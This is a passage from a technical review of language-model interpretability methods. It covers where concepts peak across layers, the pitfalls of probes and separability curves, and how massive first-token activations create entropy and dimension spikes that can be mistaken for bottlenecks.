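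When a concept has an early and a late peak, the directions at the two peaks also differ, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41 depending on the concept. In a companion preprint, *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed the direction through each zone for 17 concepts in 29 models. The average cosine between a zone's first and last layers was 0.285. To check for sampling noise, he split the texts in half and estimated the direction at a single layer from each half. In seven models, the two estimates had a cosine of about 0.97. He made this check at the peak, where the signal is strongest, and says that estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier. Noise is still unlikely to account for the whole difference.

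The direction between two averages can turn even if no existing content moves, so this rotation doesn't confirm the worry that a concept changes direction between layers, which would defeat the logit lens. Suppose an early layer writes a difference of length 1 along one direction, and a later layer adds a difference of length 2 at right angles to it. The cosine between the old and new directions is then 0.45, although the first difference has not moved. The rotation shows that the two classes differ in a new way, but the model may have either moved the old content or computed something more.

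The location of the main peak is also less stable than the curves suggest. The first version of *The Concept Allocation Zone* reported that concepts peaked in a similar order in different models, with a positive rank correlation in all 26 models and a median of 0.473. In the second version, the median was 0.05, and the correlation was positive in 17 of 29 models. That version defines a concept's main zone by a score that combines the peak's height above its surroundings, the zone's width and how concentrated the states are. Using the tallest peak instead, with the same texts and models, raises the median to 0.43, so whether the models appear to share an order depends on how the main peak is chosen.

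New data can also move a peak. After Henry rebuilt the set of texts, the main peak for credibility in the largest version of GPT-2 moved from layer 29 to layer 45. In a check on four models, replacing the texts Claude wrote with texts from 14 different models shifted peaks by a median of about 9 percent of the model's depth. The second version reports that none of the framework's seven advance predictions was confirmed.

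### Removing a concept at its peak

One of those predictions concerned intervention. If a zone is where the model builds a concept, removing the concept's direction in the middle of the zone should suppress the concept most for the least damage to everything else. The removal, called directional ablation, replaces each state $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

which deletes the component along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

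The prediction failed. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the direction persisted after the zone, and removing it worked about equally well at any of those layers. Damage to unrelated text was smallest in late layers, so the best place to intervene was past the zone. The layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. A later evaluation by Henry on 17 concepts rated the prediction partially supported because the region somewhat affected the result, although choosing the peak within the region still failed.

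The strength of a peak also poorly predicted the effect of removing the direction there. Removing it at some prominent early zones had almost no effect on the final separation, while removing it at less prominent deep ones reduced the separation by about 30 percent. *The Concept Allocation Zone* therefore states that a zone does not show where the causal work happens, which may be away from the peak or outside the zone.

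These tests are also partly circular. S measures the distance between class averages, and the ablation removes the direction in which they differ, so the distance at the ablated layer must drop to zero whether or not the model uses the concept. Only the reduction that remains at the last layer is informative, and even that concerns the geometry of the states, not the model's answers. In a small test on next-token predictions, removing a direction at the peak did no better than removing one at a matched control layer.

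In a companion preprint, Henry compared removing a concept's direction at the peak with removing it at the layer just after each zone, where he expected the direction to have settled. The later removal reduced the final separation more in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. This could reflect a settled direction, or it could reflect depth, since a later intervention leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild what it lost. When he compared the layers just after the zones with other layers at similar depth, removal after the zones had the larger effect in only 263 of the 493 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. He concludes that the advantage comes from depth and not from the boundary of the zone.

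Another control in the same preprint removed random directions instead of the concept's direction. Removing the concept's direction reduced separation by 66 percent on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by less than 0.1 percent. The result therefore depends strongly on which direction is removed, but the control doesn't help locate where the concept forms, because directions taken from the peak and from other layers can both pass it.

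### Peaks in other studies

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained classifiers at each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, using texts designed to require different amounts of integration. The simplest task was to predict from a phrase like "An apple" whether the object had a certain property, such as being edible. Accuracy peaked at layers 2 to 7. For relations between two items, such as whether a tractor is likely to be found on a farm, accuracy peaked at layers 8 to 12. For analogies between two pairs of items, it peaked at layers 10 to 15.

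The order fits the idea that the model combines simple meanings into more complex ones as depth increases. But a second experiment shows that the layer where a concept peaks isn't fixed. Bogdan added about 100 words of identical filler after each text and read the state at the last filler word. The classifiers could still recover facts about the opening words, but the peaks moved to deeper layers. The concepts were the same, so the shift reflects where in the text he read the state and how many layers the information took to get there. Adding the filler before the text instead had almost no effect.

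In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each had two peaks, one around layers 12 to 16 and one around layers 25 to 33. The peaks were clearest in what attention and the feed-forward blocks added to the residual stream. Information from before the filler became most readable near the second peak. Bogdan speculates that the model may process local phrases first and the wider text later.

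*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) looks for the steepest rise instead of the highest point. It trains probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and scores each state by its dot product with the probe's direction. The "belief point" is the layer where the average score of texts that have the property rises most in a single step. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness.

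The measure can't establish that the belief point is a moment of decision, although the name suggests one. It uses only the positive class's average score, so it would rise just as steeply even if the negative class's scores rose by the same amount. It also doesn't correct for the length of the state. If a layer doubled every state's length without changing its direction, the scores would double too. The same paper found that for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, two features in the first layer already carried most of the signal that predicted the probe's score. One responded to insults about mental capacity, the other to expletives and slurs. Much of the evidence for toxicity was therefore available more than twenty layers before the belief point.

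In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured separation for individual tokens and image patches that people had labelled as belonging to a concept or not. For example, the patches of a photograph that show a car belong to the concept "car". In one set of photographs, the researchers measured the share of a concept's patches that scored above 98 percent of patches from images without the concept. This share grew through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones, but at its highest it averaged only about 40 percent, so most patches that showed the concept were still hard to distinguish from patches that did not.

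A few patches gave a much clearer signal, so the researchers used the highest score in each image to decide whether the concept was present. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, this method detected image concepts best at about 78 to 90 percent of the model's depth, while the best layers for text concepts were more spread out. On one collection of photographs, using the highest score gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over patches and 0.36 for using only the last token. F1 measures detection quality and has a maximum of 1. A curve based on the last token, like those in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, could therefore miss a concept that is clear elsewhere in the input.

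The theory behind this result offers a reason why separation may keep growing after a concept has formed. Goldberg and colleagues consider an idealized attention head that both looks for a concept's direction and writes along it. If two tokens differ by $\Delta_l$ in their scores at layer $l$, then

$$\Delta_{l+1} = (1 + \lambda\gamma \bar V)\,\Delta_l.$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the head writes along the direction, $\gamma$ is how strongly it attends along it, and $\bar V$ measures the variation in the scores it attends to. The factor is greater than 1, so a small early difference grows at every layer. At 5 percent per layer, it would more than quadruple in 30 layers. In real models other components interfere, but a late peak could still result from repeated amplification of a difference present from the start.

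The table puts these locations side by side, with depth as a share of the model's layers.

| Source | Model | Distinction | Measure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan | Llama-3.2-3B | property of one object | highest accuracy | 7–25% |
| Bogdan | Llama-3.2-3B | relation between two items | highest accuracy | 29–43% |
| Bogdan | Llama-3.2-3B | analogy | highest accuracy | 36–54% |
| Palit and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | truthfulness | steepest rise in score | 54% |
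| Palit and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | truthfulness | steepest rise in score | 6% |
| Palit and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | toxicity | steepest rise in score | 85% |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | objects and materials in images | best detection | 78–90% |
| *The Concept Allocation Zone* | GPT-2, largest | negation | main peak of S | 27% |
| *The Concept Allocation Zone* | GPT-2, largest | credibility | main peak of S | 94% |

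The spread partly reflects real differences between concepts, as Bogdan's three tasks suggest. But the studies also differ in what they measure and where in the input they measure it, so we can't conclude from the table that credibility forms later than truthfulness. Even with the same measure, truthfulness falls in the middle of one model and at the first step of the other.

### How a false peak arises

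A probe can succeed without finding any concept if it has enough dimensions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in general position, which means that no point lies in the flat subspace through the others. Adding an extra entry of 1 to each of $d+1$ such points turns them into the rows of an invertible square matrix, so some set of weights gives each point whatever output the researcher chose. A state in GPT-2's largest version has 1,600 entries, so a probe could perfectly separate 500 states even if their labels were random.

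Accuracy on the training texts is therefore almost meaningless, and researchers need to test the probe on held-out texts. Even held-out texts can be too similar to the training texts. If the training set contains "A church and an organ" and the test set contains "An organ and a church", a probe can get the answer right by recognizing the pair. In his test of objects and scenes, Bogdan kept all texts about the same object together, so no object appeared in both training and testing.

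S doesn't involve fitting a classifier, but chance affects it too, because the averages of two random samples are almost never equal. With 250 independent texts in each class and no real difference between the classes, S would still be about √(2/250), or 0.09. A curve near this level is consistent with no separation.

Choosing the best of many layers creates a different error. Suppose a probe guesses at random on 100 held-out texts. Its accuracy averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If 32 layers gave independent results, the best of them would average about 60 percent, and the curve would have a peak produced by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effect is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

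Shuffling the labels shows how high a peak can get by chance. The researcher assigns the labels to the texts at random, repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of the best layer, and does this many times. A real peak should exceed nearly all the peaks from shuffled labels. To estimate the accuracy at the best layer fairly, the researcher also needs to choose the layer on one set of texts and measure its accuracy on another, as Goldberg and colleagues did. Neither step tests whether the peak's location is reliable, so the researcher also has to repeat the analysis on different samples of texts and see how far the peak moves.

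The hardest error to detect comes from differences in wording between the two sets of texts. If the credible texts mention journals and the others mention rumours, a probe can separate them by vocabulary, producing a real peak that reflects word choice rather than credibility. The probe will still do well on held-out texts, because they differ in the same way. It will also beat a shuffled-label baseline, because shuffling breaks the link between the words and the labels too.

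Matched wording removes this shortcut. In the hardest analogy task, Bogdan compared texts like "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" with versions that swapped the last two items. Both versions contain the same words, and each half describes a sensible relation, so the only way to tell which analogy is valid is to compare the halves. In another task, he asked whether an animal would eat a food. He trained the classifier on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so the correct answer for each food changed between training and testing. Success on tasks like these is much better evidence of a relation than success on texts with different vocabularies.

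Another check is to plot the same curve for an untrained model with the same design and random weights. Its embeddings still differ from token to token, and its attention still mixes earlier tokens into the last position, so its activations still reflect differences in wording. If its curve has the same early rise, learning can't explain the rise. If it doesn't, the trained model has learned something relevant, though it may only have learned to emphasize certain words.

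None of these controls tests whether the labels mean what the researcher intended. Human raters checked the texts Henry used in his later work and found that none of the ten pairs for moral valence was a clean example, because the contrasting texts were morally bad when they were supposed to be neutral. The resulting curve therefore showed where the model separated good from bad, not where it recognized that a text was about morality.

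For another concept, exfiltration, the original labels were reversed for about 72 percent of the pairs. A separability curve would not have revealed the mistake. If the errors were random, they would shrink the distance between the class averages to 44 percent of its true value at every layer and increase the spread within the classes. S would be lower throughout, but it would still peak at the same layers.

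### Separable without a word

A layer can separate two classes almost perfectly while the logit lens shows no word for the difference. This can happen when the concept's direction has no effect on the logits, as in the earlier example of France, or when it is nearly at right angles to the relevant words' rows in the unembedding matrix. Suppose the two class averages lie 4 units apart and the standard deviation along the line between them is 0.5. A linear probe would then misclassify fewer than one text in 10,000. If a word's row has length 1 and a cosine of 0.02 with that line, the word's logit differs between the classes by only 0.08, ignoring normalization. That changes its odds against any word the concept doesn't affect by about 8 percent, which would hardly move a word ranked in the thousands.

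The model may also represent a concept when the word for it is an unlikely continuation of the text. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues neutrally. The model can represent the message as toxic while predicting that the platform "removed" it.

To test whether the model computes toxicity separately from its next-token prediction, the researchers replaced its feed-forward blocks with networks that approximate them using a limited number of active features. They then traced which features contributed to the probe's toxicity score and which to the next token's logit. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the top token. Removing the features that contributed only to the logit changed the top token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8.

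The separation was incomplete. Removing the features that contributed to both the probe's score and the next-token prediction lowered the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed the top token in 38 percent of cases. For truthfulness, removing the probe's features changed the top token in a quarter of cases in Gemma-2-2B and didn't noticeably change the probe's score in Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers also chose each set of features for contributing to one result and not the other, so some contrast was inevitable. The toxicity results still show that a probe's score can depend on features that have little influence on the next word. The lens may therefore show no word for a concept at the layer where a probe detects it best.

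## Spikes in variance and dimension

A separability curve needs two labelled sets of texts, but researchers also plot curves that need no labels and show how widely a model's states spread out at each layer. Some of these curves change abruptly in the first few layers. The best-documented early changes come from a few very large numbers that hardly depend on the text, and a curve computed without labels can't be tied to any particular concept. A sudden narrowing is therefore not enough to show a structural bottleneck, meaning a narrow set of states through which the model's use of a concept must pass.

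### What varies, and how to count dimensions

"Variance" can mean spread across inputs, across the entries of one state, or across the vocabulary logits, and these can change independently. In the three-token model used earlier, the entries of the state (4, 3) have a variance of 0.25, and those of (40, 30) have a variance of 25. The final normalization removes this difference in scale, so both states give the same logits, with a variance of about 2. If every text led to the state (4, 3), the variance across inputs would be zero, but the variance would still be 0.25 across the entries and about 2 across the logits.

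Most studies collect many states from one layer and ask how evenly their variance spreads over the available directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, and let $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be its share of the total. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

If the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero in the rest, the participation ratio is $k$. So it counts the directions in use, weighted heavily towards those with the most variance.

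Matrix entropy uses the same kind of shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Its exponential also counts directions, but gives more weight to those with small shares. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, define a family of such entropies, and the exponential of one member equals the participation ratio. They calculate the shares without first subtracting the average state. Adding the same long vector to every state would therefore lower the entropy without changing the differences between the states.

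The result also depends on which states go into the calculation. Skean and colleagues' prompt entropy uses the states of all the tokens in a single text, so it measures how different the positions are. Their dataset entropy uses one average state per text and measures how different the texts are. Prompt entropy can fall at a layer where the texts remain as distinct as before.

Intrinsic dimension counts the independent directions in which a state can move locally, even if the states lie on a curved surface. States spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, because the circle extends equally in two directions, but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring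 states. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius grows as the radius to the power $d$, so reaching twice as many neighbours requires a radius about $2^{1/d}$ times as large. If the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour is typically 1.41 times the distance to the $k$-th, the dimension is about 2, while a ratio of 1.07 gives a dimension of about 10.

### Explicit claims of a bottleneck

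"Early-layer bottleneck" is not an established term, and no study appears to claim that an early spike in a transformer marks a bottleneck in concept formation. The closest explicit claims are about the middle layers or a network without attention. The idea of an early bottleneck is inferred from variance and dimension curves and needs to be tested separately.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* makes the most explicit claim, which concerns layer 20 of Mamba. The effective rank of the states rises from 6.25 at layer 19 to 7.59 at layer 20, then falls to 6.49 at layer 21. The states therefore spread over more directions at layer 20 than at either neighboring layer, and after the supposed compression they are no narrower than at layer 19. Variance rises across all three layers, with the larger increase after layer 20. The paper interprets this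 rise as growing selectivity, but a single coordinate with a growing range would also produce it.

*In Machina N400* (2025) compares how Phi-2, a 32-layer transformer, processes sentences containing a semantic violation, a word that makes no sense in its context, with how it processes control sentences. In layers 1 to 6, the states for violations had a higher participation ratio than those for controls, by at most 1.9 dimensions. The two curves met at layer 12, which the paper calls the "mid-stack bottleneck", and in deeper layers the ratio was slightly lower for violations. This crossing shows only that the states for both sets of sentences spread over equally many directions there. Violations were easiest to distinguish from controls around layers 22 to 24, at least ten layers later.

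Skean and colleagues use the term for a dip in prompt entropy halfway through models that predict the next token. The dip is large, and they tested it in several ways, but the usual explanation for it has since changed.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports the curve that looks most like an early bottleneck, though it doesn't claim to have found one. The study looks for layers whose states could help speed up text generation. In Llama-3.1-8B, matrix entropy is high at the first layer, drops sharply, then rises to a peak around layer 27. Qwen3-4B also has a high-low-high curve, which peaks at layer 28. Because entropy is high at Llama's first layer, the study requires any layer it selects for high entropy to lie past the middle of the stack.

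| Source | Model and layer | Statistic | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* | Mamba, layer 20 | entropy, variance, effective rank | neighbouring layers, training behaviour |
| *In Machina N400* | Phi-2, layer 12 | participation ratio | control sentences |
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia-410M, middle layers | prompt entropy | other architectures, random and repeated tokens, training checkpoints |
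| *Surfing the Activation Wave* (no bottleneck claim) | Llama-3.1-8B, after the first layer | matrix entropy | a second model |

### What one coordinate can do

Suppose a layer's states have 1,000 entries, and within each of two classes of text the entries vary independently with a variance of 1. The participation ratio within a class is 1,000. At the next layer, the variance of one entry rises to 9,000 for reasons that have nothing to do with the classes. The ratio becomes

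$$\frac{(999 + 9{,}000)^2}{999 + 9{,}000^2} \approx 1.2.$$

The exponential of the matrix entropy falls from 1,000 to about 2.8. The other 999 entries vary exactly as they did before, so nothing has had to pass through a bottleneck, even though the layer seems by either measure to have lost nearly all its dimensions.

The outlier also lowers the separation measure $S$, which Henry uses to locate concepts. $S$ is the distance between the averages of the two classes divided by the spread within the classes. If the averages lie 10 apart, with the difference entirely in the other 999 entries, $S$ falls from 10/√1,000, or 0.316, to 10/√9,999, or 0.100. A linear classifier can ignore the outlier, and without it the averages are still ten standard deviations apart, so the best classifier would misclassify fewer than one text in a million at either layer. If a later layer removes the outlier, $S$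 returns to 0.316. A researcher with only the curve would see separation triple in one step and might place the concept there, though nothing about the concept has changed.

The difference-of-means direction is even more vulnerable when it is estimated from a limited sample. With 250 texts in each class, the two averages typically differ by about 8.5 along the outlier entry by chance alone, almost as much as the true distance of 10. The estimated direction then points largely along the outlier, and classifying new texts by their dot product with it would be only about 52 or 53 percent accurate. The concept would seem to disappear at this layer and return once the outlier was gone, while the accuracy of a well-trained probe would stay the same.

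Vocabulary readings can also change. In a text where the outlier entry is 95, the root mean square of the state rises from about 1 to about 3.2, so the final normalization shrinks every other entry to roughly a third. If the unembedding doesn't use the outlier, all the logits shrink by the same factor and their variance falls to a tenth. A 3-logit lead of one word over another shrinks to 0.95, which lowers the odds from 20 to 1 to 2.6 to 1. The layer where a word first appears could therefore move if it is defined by probability, but not if it is defined by rank, because the order of the words stays the same.

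The 36-layer model Pythia 12B shows a change of this kind. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers by treating each matrix as a long list of numbers and taking the cosine between the lists. They found that layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions, which dominate the covariance from then on. Without those two dimensions, the abrupt change disappeared and similarity declined smoothly as layers grew further apart. In the hypothetical example, the same cosine between the two layers is 0.035 with the outlier and 1 without it.

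The two dimensions also affected the tuned lens. Maps that Belrose and colleagues trained on layers with the outliers transferred poorly to layers without them, but less poorly in the opposite direction. Lenses stop transferring across layer 4, but the model is unlikely to be reorganizing its concepts there, because the remaining dimensions drift smoothly.

### Very large values on the first token

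Real outliers often come from a few token positions, whereas the hypothetical one varies in every text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama-2-7B, these occur in two fixed dimensions, 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the input. The paper describes them as constant bias terms that the model needs to work properly.

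A value that is constant across a few positions still adds to the variance when a researcher pools all positions. If a coordinate is about 950 at one position in a hundred and near zero at the others, its variance is about 9,000, the same as in the example. The two outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B may have arisen this way.

These values tend to appear suddenly. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them to a single layer in each model they examined, where the values grow several hundredfold. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7 of 36, and before it the first token's state is similar in size to those of other tokens. At layer 7, the normalization before the feed-forward block amplifies the first token much more than the rest, because that token's content lies in coordinates with large learned gains. The feed-forward block then turns the amplified input into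 a very large output, which the residual stream carries to later layers.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to one coordinate of the feed-forward block's input, whose position is fixed for each model. Once that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the block's output grows roughly with the square of its input. This helps explain why the spike is so abrupt, since a single block can turn a modest difference from earlier layers into an enormous one.

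The link to compression comes from Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Take the states of all tokens in one text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The researchers prove that the largest direction accounts for at least

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of states, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other states line up with the first.

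Suppose a text has 101 tokens, and the first token's state is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then $M$ is 10,000 and $R$ is 100, in units of an ordinary token's squared length. Even if $\alpha$ is zero, one direction has 99 percent of the total. However much the other hundred tokens differ from each other, the entropy can be at most about 0.10, compared with a maximum of 4.6, so its exponential is at most about 1.1.

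The researchers found the predicted pattern in transformers from several families. They measured states on roughly 7,500 maths problems in six of these models, which had between 410 million and about 8 billion parameters. The norm of the first token's state typically grew by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between layers 0 and 5, and entropy dropped at the same layer. Layer-to-layer changes in norm and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In Pythia-410M, the transition happened at layer 5 regardless of the input.

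They also tested the cause by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the starting token in Llama 3 8B, leaving everything else in place. Normalized entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The same cause probably explains the sharp drop after the first layer in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, which studied a closely related model. In models that develop the large values in more than one stage, removing one stage only partly reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it.

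When a text begins with a special start token, this compression can't be a bottleneck for a concept. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the start token takes in information only from itself, and its state at any given layer is the same in every text. That state can't carry information about whether a text mentions France, and exchanging it between two texts would change nothing. The spike's occurrence at a fixed layer is some evidence of structure, but it can't locate a concept because the spike doesn't depend on the input.

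Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so an ordinary word occupies the first position. The first token's state can depend on that word but not on anything after it. Shi and colleagues found that this dependence largely disappears after layer 7, where the first token's states for different texts have almost the same direction and size.

### Why the model still needs these values

The early spike may matter for a different reason, because it changes how attention behaves. Each attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the positions it can attend to, even when none is useful. Many heads put most of that weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalization turns a state with a few enormous entries into a sparse, nearly constant vector, which gives heads a reliable target. The first token contributes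 very little when a head attends to it, so the head has almost no effect.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use this to propose a theory of what layers at different depths do. In their theory, early layers mix information from many positions. Once the large values appear, sinks halt the mixing and the states compress, and the last layers then refine the prediction. In Llama 3 8B, removing the large values also removed the sinks. If the strongest form of this theory were right, the model would have to combine the information for any concept that depends on several words before the spike, so the spike would play a role in concept formation.

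The measurements support a weaker version of the claim. The paper's mixing score measures how evenly each head spreads its attention. A head that puts 90 percent of its weight on the first token and 10 percent on one relevant word scores low, but if the first token contributes almost nothing, nearly everything the head adds comes from the relevant word. A low score therefore shows that attention has become selective, but information may still be moving between tokens. In some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer, which would leave very little time to combine information from a whole text. The researchers also found that the strength of middle-layer sinks varies with the prompt.

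Damaging a model can give misleading results, as Shi and colleagues' attempt to reduce the first token's influence shows. Starting at the layer where the large values appear, they zeroed the coordinates of the first token's attention input that had the largest normalization gains. In an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, zeroing 10 percent of the coordinates slightly raised the MMLU score, from 53.8 to 54.3 percent. Zeroing all of them lowered it to 27.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and lowered the average over five tests from 64.4 to 37.9.

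When the researchers fine-tuned the model with the full mask in place, the average recovered to 62.2. The model had relied on a nearly constant signal but could learn to do without most of it, so the collapse does not prove that everything the model knows runs through the first token. Losing the signal ruined answers about every subject, as one would expect from a general malfunction rather than the loss of a particular concept.

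### Compression in the middle layers

The same large values are also relevant to the better-known dip in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy on Wikipedia text dipped strongly around the middle of Pythia-410M, stayed high throughout BERT, which attends in both directions, and was comparatively flat in Mamba. Larger Pythia models had deeper dips. An image model that predicts patches in sequence also had one, while four image models trained in other ways did not. The researchers concluded that predicting the next item forces a model to filter its input halfway through, and called the result an information bottleneck.

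Tests on unusual text supported this. Repeating tokens lowered entropy in Pythia's middle layers, while replacing tokens with random ones raised it mostly in the first few layers. During training, entropy fell steadily in the middle layers but changed little in the earliest layers after the beginning. The dip is therefore learned and responds to the input, so it is not a simple measurement error. But these tests don't show what has been compressed. Text that repeats one word has less variety to begin with, so its lower entropy is not evidence of a filter.

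Another measurement by Skean and colleagues fits the large-activation explanation better. They calculated entropy at several points inside each layer. The outputs of attention and the feed-forward block were only mildly compressed, and entropy dropped markedly after the model added them to the residual stream. Once an early layer has written a very large first-token state, it persists in the stream. The blocks' own outputs in later layers need not contain that state, so they would look far less compressed. Skean and colleagues instead interpreted the addition as a noise filter.

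Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, now attribute the dip to the first token. On this account, the early drop and the middle dip are parts of one curve. Entropy falls when the large values appear, stays low while they last, and recovers towards the end as the other tokens' states grow to a similar size. In roughly the last 15 percent of layers, the size ratio between the first token's state and the rest drops from over 1,000 to under 10. Entropy can therefore stay low across many layers without any filtering of concepts.

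The main argument for a meaningful bottleneck is that middle layers are useful. Skean and colleagues tested each layer's states on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, and found that the best intermediate layer beat the last by 2 to 16 percent on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated these tasks on larger models and found the best results between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the layers. That range overlaps the compressed phase, but it covers half the layers, so some overlap was almost inevitable. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared entropy and representation quality more closely and concluded that the layer with the lowest entropy is not the one with the best representations.

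A simpler explanation for the usefulness of middle layers, which requires no compression, is that their states already combine the words of a text but aren't yet specialized for predicting the next one. The ablation in Llama 3 8B could help decide between the two explanations if someone measured how well each layer's states sort texts once the compression is removed.

### A peak in dimension

Cheng and colleagues avoided the first token by using only the last token of each text. They studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, all with 32 layers and states of 4,096 entries. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, split each set into five groups, and estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer.

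The estimates were in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, dimension rose to a broad peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT the peak lasted from about layer 17 to 23. The states expand in the layers where one might have expected a bottleneck, and in several of these models the peak overlaps with the layers where prompt entropy is low. The two results are compatible because prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, including the first token, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many texts.

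Part of any early rise at the last position comes from information arriving from the other tokens. To test whether this explains the peak, the researchers shuffled the order of the tokens in each collection. The last position still had as much information to receive, but dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, and in Pythia the peak grew and sharpened during training. The arrival of information alone would have produced some expansion in both the shuffled sequences and the untrained models, so the peak reflects something the models learned about coherent language.

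The peak also coincided with changes in what the states represent. For each text, the researchers found the nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how near that neighbour ranked at another layer. Most pairs of texts that were neighbours around the peak had not been neighbours at the first layer. Probes for grammar and meaning, and classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, performed poorly before the peak and fairly well from about the peak onward. Across the five models, those with an earlier peak predicted text better, though five models are too few to show that the timing matters in general.

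These controls make the peak the most convincing early change in any label-free curve. It is good evidence that many kinds of abstract information become easier to extract in roughly the same layers. It can't show where a particular concept forms, because the estimate covers everything that varies between texts. It also doesn't support the idea of a bottleneck, since the model uses more directions there than before or after. Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with preliminary evidence from earlier work that meaning is processed in the low-dimensional valley after the peak.

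Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found a related expansion using the participation ratio. They used 1,000 Wikipedia sequences per condition, all ending in a full stop so that any variation in the last state had to come from the preceding text. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the ratio rose and then fell in the early layers before settling. Coherent text tended to produce higher values than shuffled text, and untrained models had differently shaped curves. Because two quite different measures agree, the early expansion is less likely to come from the way Cheng and colleagues estimated dimension.

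Reading the last token doesn't fully protect against outliers, because in some models the first full stop also has very large values. Haim and McNamee divided each state by its length to limit the influence of outliers, which made the estimates for Mistral more consistent. This helps when a few states are much longer than the rest, but it helps less when one coordinate dominates every state. In the example with 1,000 entries, if the outlier has a bell-shaped distribution, dividing by length raises the participation ratio only from 1.2 to about 2.2, while leaving out the coordinate restores it to 999.

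### Checking a spike

A researcher who finds a sharp early change can repeat the calculation with the known causes removed. Some of these checks already have published results.

| Check | Result that counts against a concept-related change | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the coordinates with the largest variance | The spike disappears | Pythia 12B: only a smooth drift remains |
| Leave out the first token, and other tokens with very large states | The spike disappears | Llama 3 8B: shrinking the first token's state prevents the entropy drop |
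| Shuffle the words | The spike remains | Intrinsic-dimension peak: absent, so it passes |
| Use an untrained model | The spike remains | Intrinsic-dimension peak: absent, so it passes |
| Use an unrelated concept | The same change occurs at the same layer | Pythia-410M: the transition is at layer 5 for every input |

The first two checks drop a coordinate or a token only from the calculation, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so their results concern only the statistic. Setting the same values to zero while the model runs can disrupt every later layer, as the full mask did in Qwen3-4B.

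The check with unrelated concepts is especially useful for the separation measure $S$. An outlier increases the spread within the classes but doesn't change the distance between them, so when it disappears, $S$ rises by about the same factor for every concept measured on similar texts. If $S$ triples at one layer for credibility, negation and a random split of the texts, the cause is their shared denominator, the within-class spread. If $S$ rises only for credibility, the outlier can't explain the rise, but a difference in wording between the credible and non-credible texts still could.

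Researchers should also repeat the analysis on other models, but only after the other checks, because the artefacts recur across models too. The very large values appear at the first layer of Llama 3 8B, around layer 5 of 24 in Pythia-410M and at layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Transformers generally store a large constant on the first token, and if this produces a spike in the first fifth or so of every model, researchers might mistake it for a general law of how transformers form concepts.

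## Tests by intervention

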